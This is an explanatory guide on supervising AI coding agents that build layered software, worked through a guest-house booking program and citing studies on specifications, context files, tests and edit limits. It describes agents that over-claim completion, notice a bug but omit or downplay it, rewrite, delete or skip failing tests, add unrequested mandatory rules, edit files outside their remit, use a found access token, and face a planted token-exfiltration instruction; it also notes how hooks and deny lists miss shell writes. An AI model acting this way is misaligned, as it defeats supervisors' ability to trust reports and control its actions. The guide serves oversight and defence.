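# Supervising AI coding agents in layered software projects

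## Layered software and the agents that write it

A coding agent, also called an AI coding assistant, is a language model (a program that produces text, including code, in response to text) that can read and edit the files of a software project and run commands in it. A person gives the agent a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the agent changes the code. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

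The supervisor of a coding agent wants to control the result without writing the program by hand or, in a large project, reading every line of it. This is difficult because the agent produces both the code and the account of what the code does. Organising the program into layers, each built on the ones below, is an old method that makes the problem easier to manage. The supervisor can settle the design first, then give the agent one layer at a time and check each before anything else depends on it.

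### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, permissions and instructions, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven such systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The smallest of the eleven, Mini-SWE-Agent, needs about 100 lines of code for a loop around a single tool, the command line, while Claude Code has 43 tools.

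The loop is much the same across coding agents. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for OpenAI's agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a command, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of rounds. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for fixing failing tests: the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

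Each round adds text to the prompt, but a model can take in only a limited amount at once (its context window). Near the limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit detailed instructions from early in the conversation, and advises users to put lasting rules in a context file, a text file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that the agent reads when a session starts.

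The loop ends when the model stops asking for tools and writes to the user. Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". This message hands control back to the user, and the basic loop does not check it against the files. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops work on an ordinary request when it judges that it has finished or needs more context, and the result is something the agent "believes works". Some harnesses add a check at this point, and Barbaste and colleagues list "verify-on-stop guards" among the patterns they found. Without one, the user has to check the work using the changed files, the final message and usually a record of the session. Claude Code, for instance, saves each message, tool use and result in a plain text file on the user's machine.

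### A booking program in four layers

A layer is a part of a program that may use the parts below it but not those above it. Take a small program with which a guest house books its rooms. From the bottom up, it has four layers:

1. Storage keeps the bookings and returns them on request.
2. The booking rules decide whether the guest house can accept a requested stay.
3. The service receives a request, has the rules check it and, if the answer is yes, has storage save it.
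4. The web page shows the guest a form and then the answer.

Microsoft's *N-tier architecture style*, a guide for software designers, has the same one-way rule and distinguishes two versions of it. A layer in a closed architecture may call only the layer directly beneath it, while a layer in an open one may call any layer beneath it. The booking program is open because the service calls storage directly to save a booking. A closed version would have fewer dependencies to track, but the rules layer would have to pass on every save request without adding anything to it. The layers are divisions of the code and need not run on separate machines, so all four could run on one laptop.

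Adjacent layers need an interface contract, which lists the names, inputs, outputs and errors that the upper layer may rely on. The contract for the booking rules might consist of one function, `can_book`, which takes a room, an arrival date and a departure date. It returns yes or no, or an error if the departure is not later than the arrival. Whoever writes the service needs to know only the contract, and whoever maintains the rules can change their inner workings as long as the contract holds. The contract must also define what the answer means. If "yes" means that the stay clashes with no existing booking, the contract must define what counts as a clash.

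### The overlap rule and its bug

A guest who arrives on the 3rd and leaves on the 5th uses the room for two nights, those of the 3rd and the 4th. Two stays in the same room therefore keep out of each other's way if one ends on or before the day the other starts. Let one stay run from *a* to *d* and the other from *a′* to *d′*. They do not clash when *d* ≤ *a′* or *d′* ≤ *a*. They clash in every other case, which is to say exactly when

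*a* < *d′* and *a′* < *d*.

Two bookings clash only if each starts strictly before the other ends. A stay from the 3rd to the 5th starts before a stay from the 5th to the 7th ends (3 < 7), but the second stay does not start before the first ends (5 < 5 is false), so the guest house can accept both.

Databases commonly follow the same convention. The *Range Types* chapter of the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, uses a meeting-room reservation as its first example, and the standard form of a range includes its start and excludes its end. This convention is not obvious to everyone. In October 2021, a user asked on a PostgreSQL mailing list why two periods did not overlap "given that they share a common date". Tom Lane answered from the manual that periods with only an endpoint in common do not overlap. A guest house that wanted every room empty for a night after each stay would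 need a different rule, and a programmer cannot tell from the code which rule the owner wants.

Now suppose that an agent writes the booking rules and puts "before or on" where the contract requires "before":

*a* ≤ *d′* and *a′* ≤ *d*.

Since 5 ≤ 5 holds, the program rejects the second booking. It does not crash or print an error, and it answers correctly for any two stays that share a night or have a free night between them. But the faulty rule forces an empty night between stays, so if guests always stay two nights, a room can take only 10 stays in 30 nights instead of 15.

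The guest asks on the web page for the room from the 5th to the 7th, the page passes the dates to the service, and the service calls `can_book`. The rules layer reads the existing booking from storage and returns no. The service returns this answer to the page, which tells her that the room is unavailable. The page, service and storage all work as specified, and the error is in the rules layer, two layers below the page. A safeguard in storage, such as the constraint in PostgreSQL's manual that makes the database refuse overlapping reservations of the same room, would not expose the error either, because the rules layer rejects the request before any reservation reaches storage.

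The distance between symptom and cause can also lead an agent to make a repair in the wrong place. An agent told that the web page refuses free rooms might change the page so that it sends every departure date one day early. New bookings for the 3rd to the 5th and the 5th to the 7th then reach the rules as 3rd to 4th and 5th to 6th, and the faulty rule accepts both. The symptom is gone, but storage now holds wrong dates. If somebody later corrects the rule itself, the booking recorded as 3rd to 4th will no longer block the night of the 4th, and a guest who asks for the 4th to the 6th will get a room that is already occupied.

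### Tests, regressions and continuous integration

A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a known input and compares the output with an expected one. A project's tests together form its test suite. For the overlap rule, three tests are enough to show what matters, each with an existing booking from the 3rd to the 5th:

| Requested stay | Correct rule | Faulty rule | Test's role when someone repairs the rule |
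|---|---|---|---|
| 4th to 6th | clash | clash | pass-to-pass |
| 5th to 7th | no clash | clash | fail-to-pass |
| 6th to 8th | no clash | no clash | pass-to-pass |

A suite with only the first and last of these tests would pass on the faulty program.

The terms in the last column come from research on coding models. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a collection of programming tasks from real changes to public projects. To find which tests were relevant to each candidate change, they added the developer's tests to the project and ran them before and after applying the rest of the change. They kept only tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing. Such a test is called a fail-to-pass test, and it checks new behaviour. A pass-to-pass test passes before the change and should still pass after it. It is meant to detect a regression, which is behaviour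 that worked before a change and fails after it. In SWE-bench, a median of 51 additional tests per task check that earlier functions still work.

Both conditions remain in use. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), which describes a software repair agent, counts a task as resolved only if the new code passes the tests that reveal the issue and still passes the existing regression tests. These tests are hidden from the agent, so it cannot read or edit them.

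A test's label depends on the change being made. Once the rule is correct, the test for the 5th to the 7th passes, and it is a pass-to-pass test for every later change. If an agent tidies up the rules layer six months later and brings back the "or on", the test will catch the regression. The original bug was not a regression, because no earlier version had the rule right, so a suite that only checks existing behaviour could not have found it.

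Tests help only if somebody runs them. *Continuous Integration* (Fowler, 2024) describes a practice in which all members of a team merge their changes into the shared code at least daily, and an automated build that includes tests verifies each merge. People often use "continuous integration" to mean only the automatic checks on every change. After programmers run the tests themselves, a separate machine fetches the changed code and repeats the build, which fails if any test fails. When a project rejects any change that fails, the checks act as a gate (an automatic check that blocks a change unless a condition holds), regardless of what the agent says about its work.

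Fowler concedes that tests do not prove the absence of bugs. To set a standard for a good suite, he imagines an imp that can make simple changes to the program, such as reversing a condition, but cannot change the tests. Whatever damage the imp does, some test should fail. Swapping "before" for "before or on" is one such change. Unlike the imp, a coding agent can also edit the tests unless somebody prevents it.

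### The steps of the method

Each step in supervising an agent on a layered program addresses a problem in the booking example. The person first specifies the layers and their contracts, because an agent that isn't given a definition of a clash has to make up its own. Next, the person limits what the agent may edit, since a complaint about the web page could otherwise lead it to change any file in the project. The person then has tests written from the contract to catch faults that look plausible on the screen, such as "before or on", and protects those tests so that the agent can't pass them by rewriting them. The person accepts each layer before work on the next begins, so that new code doesn't depend on a fault underneath or compensate for it. The agent's final message may declare unfinished work complete, so the person checks its reports against independent evidence. Finally, if the agent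 leaves a known fault in place or calls it minor, the person has to force a repair.

### Unnoticed, unreported and covered up

When a bug remains after an agent's work and the agent's report does not mention it, at least three different things may have happened, and they call for different remedies. People tend to say that the agent "missed" the bug or "lied". In a modest sense, a model can be said to "notice" a bug if, at some point in the session, it produces text in its reasoning or messages that identifies the faulty behaviour.

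The agent may not notice the fault. It writes the faulty rule, tests the stays from the 4th to the 6th and from the 6th to the 8th, sees both tests pass, and reports that the booking rules are complete. The report is false but consistent with everything in the session. Telling the agent to report all known problems wouldn't help, because it doesn't know of any, but testing a stay from the 5th to the 7th would reveal the fault.

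In another session the agent does try the 5th to the 7th. The software rejects the booking and the agent notes in its reasoning that this looks wrong, but in its final message it states only that the booking rules work. In a milder version, the agent mentions a small issue with same-day changeovers, which makes the loss of up to a third of the bookings sound minor. In both cases, a person can find out what happened by comparing the report with the session record.

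The agent may instead change the check. Suppose the suite already contains the test for the 5th to the 7th, and it fails. The agent could change the expected answer from "no clash" to "clash", delete the test, or mark it to be skipped. "All tests pass" would then be literally true, but the bug would still be there. The agent may do this openly and mention the updated test in its final message, so this is not just a worse form of silence. Some edits to tests are legitimate. If the owner decides to keep rooms empty for a night between guests, the old test has to change, but the agent has no authority to make that decision itself.

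An altered test is the easiest of these to detect, by comparing the test files from before and after the session. It is harder to tell whether the agent missed a bug or noticed it and didn't report it. According to Bolin, Codex receives the model's reasoning as a summary and encrypted content, so a user who finds no mention of the bug cannot conclude that the model never mentioned it. All three problems can lead to an over-claim, a report that work is complete when independent checks show that it is not. A count of over-claims therefore measures how reliable an agent's reports are, but does not show whether the agent overlooked the faults or left them out.

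## Specifying the architecture before the agent writes code

Before any code exists, the supervisor writes a specification that settles the questions the agent would otherwise guess at. An agent given only the request "build a booking program for a guest house" has to guess how many layers to make, whether the web page may read the database, what to do when the database fails, and whether one guest may arrive on the day another leaves. It can produce a working program whatever it guesses, and the guesses are hard to find in the finished code.

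### What the specification contains

For a layered program, the specification starts with the layers and the permitted direction of calls. The booking program needs only a small table:

| Layer | May call | Offers to the layer above |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | service | a form and an answer for the guest |
| Service | booking rules, storage | `request_stay`, which saves a stay or returns the reason for refusing it |
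| Booking rules | storage, for reading only | `can_book` |
| Storage | nothing | `bookings_for` and `save` |

The table is stricter than an open architecture requires. The page may not call storage, even though storage is below it, so a request can reach storage only through the service, which first checks it against the rules.

The specification must also define the data that crosses the boundaries. In this program, a date is a calendar date without a time of day, and a stay consists of a room, an arrival date and a departure date, which is the day the guest leaves. If the departure date were instead the last night of the stay, two stays would clash exactly when each starts before *or on* the last night of the other. The faulty comparison from the booking example would then be correct, so an agent could reasonably write it if the specification didn't define the departure date.

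Each layer then needs a contract that covers both its normal results and its behaviour on error. Next, the supervisor writes acceptance criteria, which are the conditions for accepting the layer, and then lists what is out of scope so that the agent doesn't add unrequested features, such as a discount system.

*Theory of Code Space* (2026), a test of how well agents understand architecture, hides five kinds of constraint in generated programs. They make a reasonable checklist: forbidden dependencies, required processing chains, access to a part only through its interface, naming and structural conventions, and the reasons behind a design. People easily forget to include the reasons, but a later reader who sees "Same-day changeovers are allowed because the cleaners finish by noon" knows when the rule may change.

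The specification doesn't have to be long. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026), a language model wrote a 926-word specification for a small coding agent, covering its interface, its behaviour (including error conditions) and its main loop. Claude Code built the agent from that text, and the new agent then built another version of itself from the same text. This is a single demonstration with no comparison group, and models may know this kind of program well.

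### The contract for the booking rules

Written out in full, the contract for `can_book` fits on one page:

```
can_book(room, arrival, departure)

INPUTS
  room        identifier of one room
  arrival     calendar date of the first night
  departure   calendar date on which the guest leaves;
              the guest does not use the room that night

ANSWER
  no          if any stored booking of the same room clashes
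              with the requested stay
  yes         otherwise

A stay from a to d clashes with a booking from a' to d' exactly when a < d' and a' < d, so a guest may arrive on the day another guest leaves.

ERRORS (the caller gets the error and no yes or no)
  InvalidStay          departure is not later than arrival
  UnknownRoom          the guest house has no such room
  StorageUnavailable   storage did not return the bookings

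CALLS
  Reads from storage. Saves nothing.
  Never calls the service or the web page.

OUT OF SCOPE
  Prices, minimum stays, two requests at the same moment.
```

The boundary day appears twice, as a formula and as a sentence. A programmer can check code against the formula, and the owner of the guest house, who might not read formulas, can confirm or reject the sentence.

`StorageUnavailable` prevents a less visible fault, in which storage fails, the code treats the missing reply as an empty list of bookings, and `can_book` approves every request. Simultaneous requests are out of scope because the rules layer only reads bookings, so it cannot stop two guests who ask for the same room at the same moment from both being approved. The storage contract must require `save` to reject an overlapping booking, as PostgreSQL's constraint does, and the service contract must define what the guest then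 sees.

The acceptance criteria are examples with known answers. Suppose storage holds one booking, for room 1 from the 3rd to the 5th:

| Request | Required result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1, 4th to 6th | no | both stays need the night of the 4th |
| Room 1, 2nd to 6th | no | the request surrounds the booking |
| Room 1, 5th to 7th | yes | the new guest arrives as the other leaves |
| Room 1, 1st to 3rd | yes | the new guest leaves as the other arrives |
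| Room 2, 3rd to 5th | yes | different room |
| Room 1, 5th to 5th | `InvalidStay` | no night between the dates |
| Room 9, 5th to 7th | `UnknownRoom` | the guest house has no room 9 |

Both changeover rows are necessary because the clash rule has two comparisons, and an agent can get one right and the other wrong. If only the first comparison mistakenly uses "before or on", the program wrongly refuses the 5th to the 7th but correctly accepts the 1st to the 3rd. If the mistake is only in the second, the program wrongly refuses the 1st to the 3rd instead.

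The contract does not specify how the layer finds a clash, so the agent can loop over the bookings or have the database compare them. The supervisor does not need to care which.

### Where to keep it

A specification that exists only in a chat is lost when the session ends. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* that teammates then cannot review it and later agents cannot read it. The specification belongs in the repository, which holds the project's files and their history. The context file suits the few rules that every session needs, because the harness loads it each time. The contracts can go in a design document and the order of work in a plan, which the agent opens as needed.

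Practitioners often advise keeping the context file short and having it point to the others, since every line takes up room in every session, even when it isn't needed. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation sets a target of under 200 lines and warns that longer files reduce adherence. One of the practitioner articles reviewed in the paper warns that Claude will often ignore a bare file path unless the context file explains why and when to read it. For the booking program, a better pointer would be "Before changing the rules folder, read docs/booking-rules.md, which defines when two stays clash."

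### Specification-first tools

Several tools turn this preparation into a fixed sequence called spec-driven development. GitHub's Spec Kit starts with a "constitution" of principles for the whole project, then has the agent write a specification, a technical plan and a list of tasks. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), which presents a competing tool, reports that Spec Kit produces roughly eight files per specification. Amazon's Kiro uses three files, for requirements, design and tasks. The clash rule and its examples would go in the requirements file, the table of layers in the design file, and "build storage, then the rules" in the tasks file.

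The tools differ in what happens to the documents afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues report from the tools' documentation that Kiro keeps one specification per feature and updates it, but *The Spec Growth Engine* says Kiro's specifications are deleted once the feature ships. A team that relies on the documents later should check whether its version of the tool keeps them.

Agarwal and colleagues also studied how people use such tools, through interviews with 21 practitioners, Reddit discussions and 266 active public repositories. Agents drafted most of the specifications, and most users, as opposed to toolmakers, read the drafts only in part or had other agents review them. Leaving drafts unread defeats much of the purpose of a specification. If the agent drafts "no two bookings may share a date" and nobody reads it, the code and the agent's own tests will agree with it, and the lost bookings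 become specified behaviour. First drafts need reading. In four projects that *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) examined, first reviews reported a blocking fault in 15 of 20 artefacts.

A document also does not force the agent to comply. *Introducing Consort* (Hartman, 2026) distinguishes tools that rely on prompts the model may ignore, those that rely on a strong specification followed by a trusted build, and those with controls the agent cannot edit. Hartman works for Databricks and is presenting a tool of the third kind, but the distinction is useful to anyone choosing between them.

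There is little controlled evidence that the full sequence produces better software. Most of the interviewees found agents more reliable with specifications but could not separate this from improvements in the models over the same period. One team on Reddit reported that specification-first work used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as direct prompting and took about twice as long, but the team could not prove any improvement in the code. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a four-month pilot of Spec Kit in three teams and states that it was not a controlled experiment. Agarwal and colleagues list earlier studies, including one of four projects and one of a course with 14 students.

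### Trials of context files

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, February 2026) tested context files more carefully, giving four pairings of agent and model the same tasks with and without a context file. The tasks were 300 from SWE-bench and 138 from twelve less familiar Python projects whose developers had written context files. Agent-generated files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% on the first set (p = 0.87) and 2% on the second (p = 0.37), while the developers' own files raised it by 2.4% (p = 0.21). None of these differences was statistically significant. Agent-generated files increased cost by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second, and developers' files increased it by up to 19%.

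The agents largely followed the instructions in the files, so a failure to follow them does not explain the result. Project overviews, which many of the files contained, did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner. File length made no significant difference either, so the 200-line target is based mainly on practitioners' experience. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), which is a reason not to have the agent write the file.

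*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) evaluated 288 attempts at real tasks from three Python repositories. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, three times under each of three conditions: no context, a full context file, and a set of topic files the agent could open on demand. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its attempts with no context and 55.6% under each of the other two conditions. Codex passed 58.8% with no context, 56.9% with the full file and 52.9% with the topic files.

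The study detected no benefit, but it could have missed a large one. Khatri puts the differences between conditions below 10 percentage points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but calls these bounds descriptive only. A simulation of the same design detected a true 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks.

Neither trial tested a specification like the one for the booking rules. Khatri's context files were general guides to style, architecture and error handling. Gloaguen and colleagues' files came from working projects. In their set of 138 tasks, an agent had already rewritten every request into a standard description with the expected behaviour and a specification, so even the runs "without context" had a specification of the task, and the trial measured what a general file added to it. All the tasks were changes to existing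 code, from which an agent can infer many of the project's conventions. The tests checked behaviour, so they would not have measured the benefit of a file that stopped the web page from calling storage.

A more specific document might have helped with some of the failures Khatri describes. In one near-miss, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent instead wrote code that tried again after a refusal. Khatri attributes this to a lack of implementation skill, but a one-line contract might have prevented it. Khatri leaves open whether context written for a particular task would help.

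### Trials on new projects

A few experiments come closer to the booking program because the agent starts with no code. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) compared Sonnet 4.6 with and without a prose description of the architecture, in three trials each, using the same functional requirements. The judge's overall score rose from 5.08 without the description to 8.42 with it. The largest gains were in adherence to the architecture and its constraints, which is partly circular, since an agent can hardly adhere to an architecture nobody has described to it. Without the description, the agent still implemented every required route (an address at which a web program answers requests), but it put the code into a flat structure around one shared store. The description changed the program's structure, but there is no sign that it added missing functions.

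*SpecFirst* (2026) found a gain in functional correctness too. One agent explored how the program should behave and recorded it in a file, and a second agent wrote the code from that file. Pass rates were higher than with a single agent for every model tested. The single agents tended to stop early, with budget left, because they judged the work complete. Some of the gain may come from the extra exploration, whose results the second agent gets through the file.

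Contracts alone do not ensure that the parts fit together. *Contract-Coding* (2026) fixed a contract, then generated the modules of a program in parallel. On its hardest task, a game with more than 25 closely connected files, 47% of attempts succeeded, compared with 30% for OpenHands, an open-source agent, and 63% for Gemini Studio, a commercial system. *Contract-Coding* attributes the shortfall to combining so many files without feedback along the way.

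Architectural rules can also make an agent's code less correct. *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) studied how agents coped with structural requirements, such as a prescribed architecture or database, while keeping the external contract the same across 80 tasks that started from nothing and 20 that added a feature. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) summarizes the result: the share of tests passed fell by 27 points on average as the requirements accumulated. A supervisor therefore has reason to prescribe the layers and contracts that make the program checkable, and to add few other rules.

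### Claims that do not match the code

A specification can also be wrong about the program it describes. In a November 2026 study, Ghimire and Damian checked the context files of 3,346 open-source projects against the code. The context files contained 41,090 claims about where files and folders are, and an estimated 2.2% of these were real errors. When a move or deletion made a claim wrong, developers or their agents corrected or removed the claim in 61% of cases, mostly in the same commit (a recorded set of changes).

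Rules about dependencies, such as "never import from the server folder in the client folder", did much worse. Of 184 rules that a program could check, at least 33 (18%) were already false when they were written. The code that broke them was usually older than the context file, and nearly all of these rules were still false at the end of the study. One project banned a library from its business code, which used that library in 107 places. Many such rules seem to describe the architecture a team wants, so an agent that reads both the rules and the code will find code that contradicts its instructions.

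Ghimire and Damian advise marking such rules as goals and enforcing the important ones with a linter, a program that checks source code against fixed rules. This is easier in a new project, because no older code conflicts with the table of layers. If the supervisor adds a check that fails whenever the web page imports storage, somebody will notice when the code and the table stop matching on that point.

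The configuration files also have more ordinary faults. In June 2026, dos Santos and colleagues derived six common mistakes from 14 practitioner articles and looked for them in 100 popular repositories. The most common, found in 62% of the files, was repeating formatting rules that a linter already enforces. Some files were too long (42%) or contained specialised instructions that belonged in a separate file (35%). The other mistakes were unexplained pointers, generated files that nobody had revised, and contradictory instructions. These figures don't measure how much damage the mistakes do.

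### How much to settle in advance

The objections to detailed specifications are much older than coding agents. Requirements change, people discover what they want by using an early version, and documents go out of date. Agarwal and colleagues heard all three objections from practitioners, many of whom skipped specifications for small changes and urgent repairs. But a small change can alter behaviour that other specifications describe. Checks can show that a document doesn't match the code, but a person still has to decide which is wrong.

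Much of the decay comes from what people put in the specifications. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to assess 1,000 documents from the repositories, and estimated that 77.6% of specifications contained implementation detail. Three quarters of those named things such as classes, functions, file paths or library versions, which can change while the intended behaviour stays the same. Practitioners added some of this detail deliberately, where they did not trust the agent or where it had no information about an internal system.

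It is better to specify the contracts and leave the implementation open. Agarwal and colleagues recommend recording the intended behaviour in a document that the team maintains, treating implementation notes as specific to a single change, and having a person write or approve the acceptance criteria even if an agent produces everything else. In their interviews, most participants who set or checked such criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not complain that verification was hard, though this shows only an association.

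Suppose the guest house owner decides to keep each room empty for a night between stays. The supervisor changes the clash rule to "before or on", deletes the sentence about same-day arrivals and changes the two changeover answers from yes to no. The inputs, errors and table of layers stay the same. A specification that also prescribed the loop, the database query and the helper function names would need more edits, and the agent would have more outdated text to follow by mistake.

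## Limiting what the agent may edit

Once the contracts exist, the supervisor can give the agent one layer to build, but an agent with access to the whole repository can still change layers the supervisor has already checked. For example, while building the booking program's service, it might edit the booking rules to make a failing test pass, or add a field to storage to make the service easier to write.

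### Seven ways to limit edits

The table lists the limits roughly from weakest to strongest. A diff shows the lines a change adds and removes, and a hook is a script that the harness runs before or after an action.

| Limit | What it stops | What it lets through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the prompt | edits by an agent that did not know the limit | any edit the model makes anyway | a sentence per task, which a summary of a long session may omit |
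| Rule in the context file | the same, in every session | the same, and edits that fit another reading of the rule | room in every session, and possible clashes with the task |
| Plan that lists the files to be touched | a wrong idea of the task, before any edit | departures from the plan | a few minutes of reading per task |
| Check of the diff | merging of changes outside the permitted files | faulty changes inside them, and effects outside the repository | a short script, and wasted work when the check fails |
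| Hook before each edit | forbidden edits at the moment of the attempt | writes by a route the script does not inspect | code to write and maintain |
| File permissions | all writes to the protected files | faulty changes in the other files | a separate account or container |
| Required human approval | whatever the reviewer recognises as wrong | whatever the reviewer overlooks | the reviewer's time, and waiting |

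Prompts, context files and plans work only if the model follows them, but they are still worth having. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) cites a review in which removing one sentence about the scope of a task raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. An agent told the limit also wastes fewer attempts on edits that a stronger control would block.

A plan lets the supervisor catch a misunderstanding before any code changes. If the plan for the service includes a file in the rules folder, the supervisor can ask why. The same list can then serve as the standard for the diff check. In Git, the usual program for tracking changes, one command is enough:

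```
git diff --no-renames --name-only main...HEAD | grep -vE '^(service|tests/service)/'
```

The check prints every committed change outside the two permitted folders, and the gate rejects the work if there are any. Without `--no-renames`, Git may list a file moved from the rules folder to the service folder only under its new name, and the check would miss its removal from the rules folder. Because the check runs after the work is done, the agent may already have written a lot of code that depends on a forbidden edit.

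A hook rejects a forbidden edit immediately, but its script can check only the input it receives. A script that checks only the file path passed to the harness's editing tool will miss a shell command that writes to the same file. Lists of forbidden commands have a similar weakness, and the review that Yan cites rates the lists shipped with products as 69.0 to 98.6% fragile.

The operating system applies file permissions to every program the agent starts, including shell commands. The agent must run under an account that doesn't own the protected files, because an owner can restore its own write access. The folders containing those files need protection too, because on Linux and macOS an account that can write to a folder can normally delete a read-only file in it and create another with the same name.

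Of the seven, only human approval lets someone judge whether an edit is right as well as where it is. It limits the agent only if the harness or the repository blocks unapproved edits and the reviewer reads each request before approving it, even when there are fifty a day.

### How often agents follow written rules

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026), the largest measurement of whether agents obey context files, matched 621 versions of these files with 6,541 commits that agents had made in 268 public repositories. One language model extracted the instructions, and another wrote scripts to check whether a commit complied with each one. The study could not test instructions such as "run the linter", which leave no trace in the files. Of the extracted instructions, 2,053 had both a working script and at least one commit to which they applied.

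On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but they followed 54.4% of instructions every time and 37.3% never. Some of this split is due to small samples, since half the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and an instruction with one commit can only score 0% or 100%. However, among instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% were still followed either always or never. An agent's compliance with a naming rule is therefore little evidence that it will obey the rule about which layer may call storage.

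Compliance also varied with the type of instruction. These are the categories with at least 30 instructions:

| Type of instruction | Instructions checked | Mean compliance | Median compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% | 100% |
| Build | 48 | 67.5% | 100% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Quality | 37 | 63.5% | 100% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100% |
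| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% | 100% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |

Architecture instructions rank second to last, which matters for a layered program, but there were only 40 of them, and their difference from the other types was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Voria and colleagues left out instructions with few commits, only the gap between implementation details and testing remained significant. The scripts also judged each changed file as a whole, so they could blame an agent for a violation that was already in a file it edited. This may affect architecture instructions most, since Ghimire and Damian found that the code already broke many dependency rules when they were written.

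Mean compliance was 66.0% for GitHub Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Copilot's lead over Claude Code persisted among instructions with more commits, but its lead over Codex, which had only 117 instructions, did not. The agents worked in different projects under different rules, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

The scripts are the weakest part of the study. One of the researchers inspected 94 of them and found that only 67 checked what the instruction required. Many of the faulty ones treated an example from the context file as a requirement, which would make compliance look too low. Others reported compliance whenever they found no violation, which would make it look too high. The study also did not compare the results with the same projects without the instructions, and agents may have followed some rules only because those rules describe what a model does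 anyway.

When a written rule isn't enough, a supervisor needs a control that can enforce it. Yan compared the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files with the controls built into Claude Code, such as deny rules for commands and paths, and a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network. Of the rules Yan's method found, which were about two thirds of those eligible, only about 4 to 16% had a control that could enforce them without extra code, depending on how close a match had to be. The controls can enforce "Do not run rails credentials", which names a command, but not "Never commit secrets or tokens", because they cannot search a commit for secrets. Limits on editing are easier to enforce this way than most security rules, because a rule like "do not edit the rules folder" names a path.

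### A rules file against a gate

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested the effects of a rules file in a controlled setting and compared them with those of a gate. Dhuri, an independent researcher, deposited the hypotheses and analysis code before the runs that counted toward the results. The rules file contained 278 words on subjects such as money arithmetic, passwords and database queries. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model worked on small Python web programs, most around 100 lines long, in three steps per program. Claude Code attempted 20 programs and the others essentially 12, with no rules file, with the rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri switched off the vendors' permission prompts and scored the code with hidden tests.

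With the rules file, three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points, while Codex CLI's score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Codex CLI scored 100% with the neutral file, which suggests that the content of the rules caused the drop rather than the presence of a file.

Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks. One required an idempotency key, a label that lets a program recognise a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a card twice. This rule applied to "any handler that can be retried" and gave webhooks and payment calls as examples. The other rule was to implement exactly what the task specified. Codex CLI made keys mandatory on routes where no task had specified them, so the hidden tests, which sent no keys, failed. Codex CLI's own tests passed, and in 11 of its 36 steps it reported the task complete when its code failed more than half of the hidden tests.

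As Dhuri acknowledges, Codex CLI's reading is defensible, because another rule in the file was to take the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement, and the hidden tests follow Dhuri's own interpretation. A better-written line might have done no harm. The study also couldn't show whether the file helped, because Dhuri found no real bugs of the targeted kinds in any condition. Still, the same sentence led three agents to write one program and the fourth to write a different one, and that ambiguity would be a serious flaw in a rule limiting what an agent may edit.

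In the second part of the trial, all the agents except Gemini CLI faced situations that tempted them to overstep. In one, the service refused a request while its documentation described an older route marked "do not use". In another, a powerful access token and a destructive administrative command were within reach. The third included a planted instruction to send the agent's token to an extra route on the service, and the fourth included a recommendation for a software package that didn't exist. In all but the last, Dhuri put a gate between the agent and a mock of the service. The gate used no language model; it checked each request against a fixed list, then blocked and logged the forbidden ones.

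Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 gated steps, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. All five attempts occurred in OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. In 45 runs with the neutral file and no gate, the same kinds of request reached the mock service 7 times, and the service rejected 3 of them.

The trial could not show whether the rules file makes an agent less likely to cross. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the runs with no file and with the rules file took place only behind the gate, so nobody knows how often those agents would have got through without the gate. One result suggests that the file mattered, but five runs are too few to settle the question. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found. With the file, no such token reached the service, although the gate blocked one attempt.

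One person wrote the rules, the programs and the hidden tests, and scored the agents' messages. Each combination of agent, program and condition ran once, and the 15 runs per condition at each boundary were fewer than the 20 Dhuri had set as the minimum for a verdict. Because the gate filtered network requests, the trial supports limits on editing only by analogy. A gate that checks file paths against a list likewise blocks edits to the listed files, whichever agent is running, but blocks nothing else.

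### Settings for building the service

In the booking program, storage and the booking rules now exist, and the agent is about to write the service. The supervisor can combine several of the limits:

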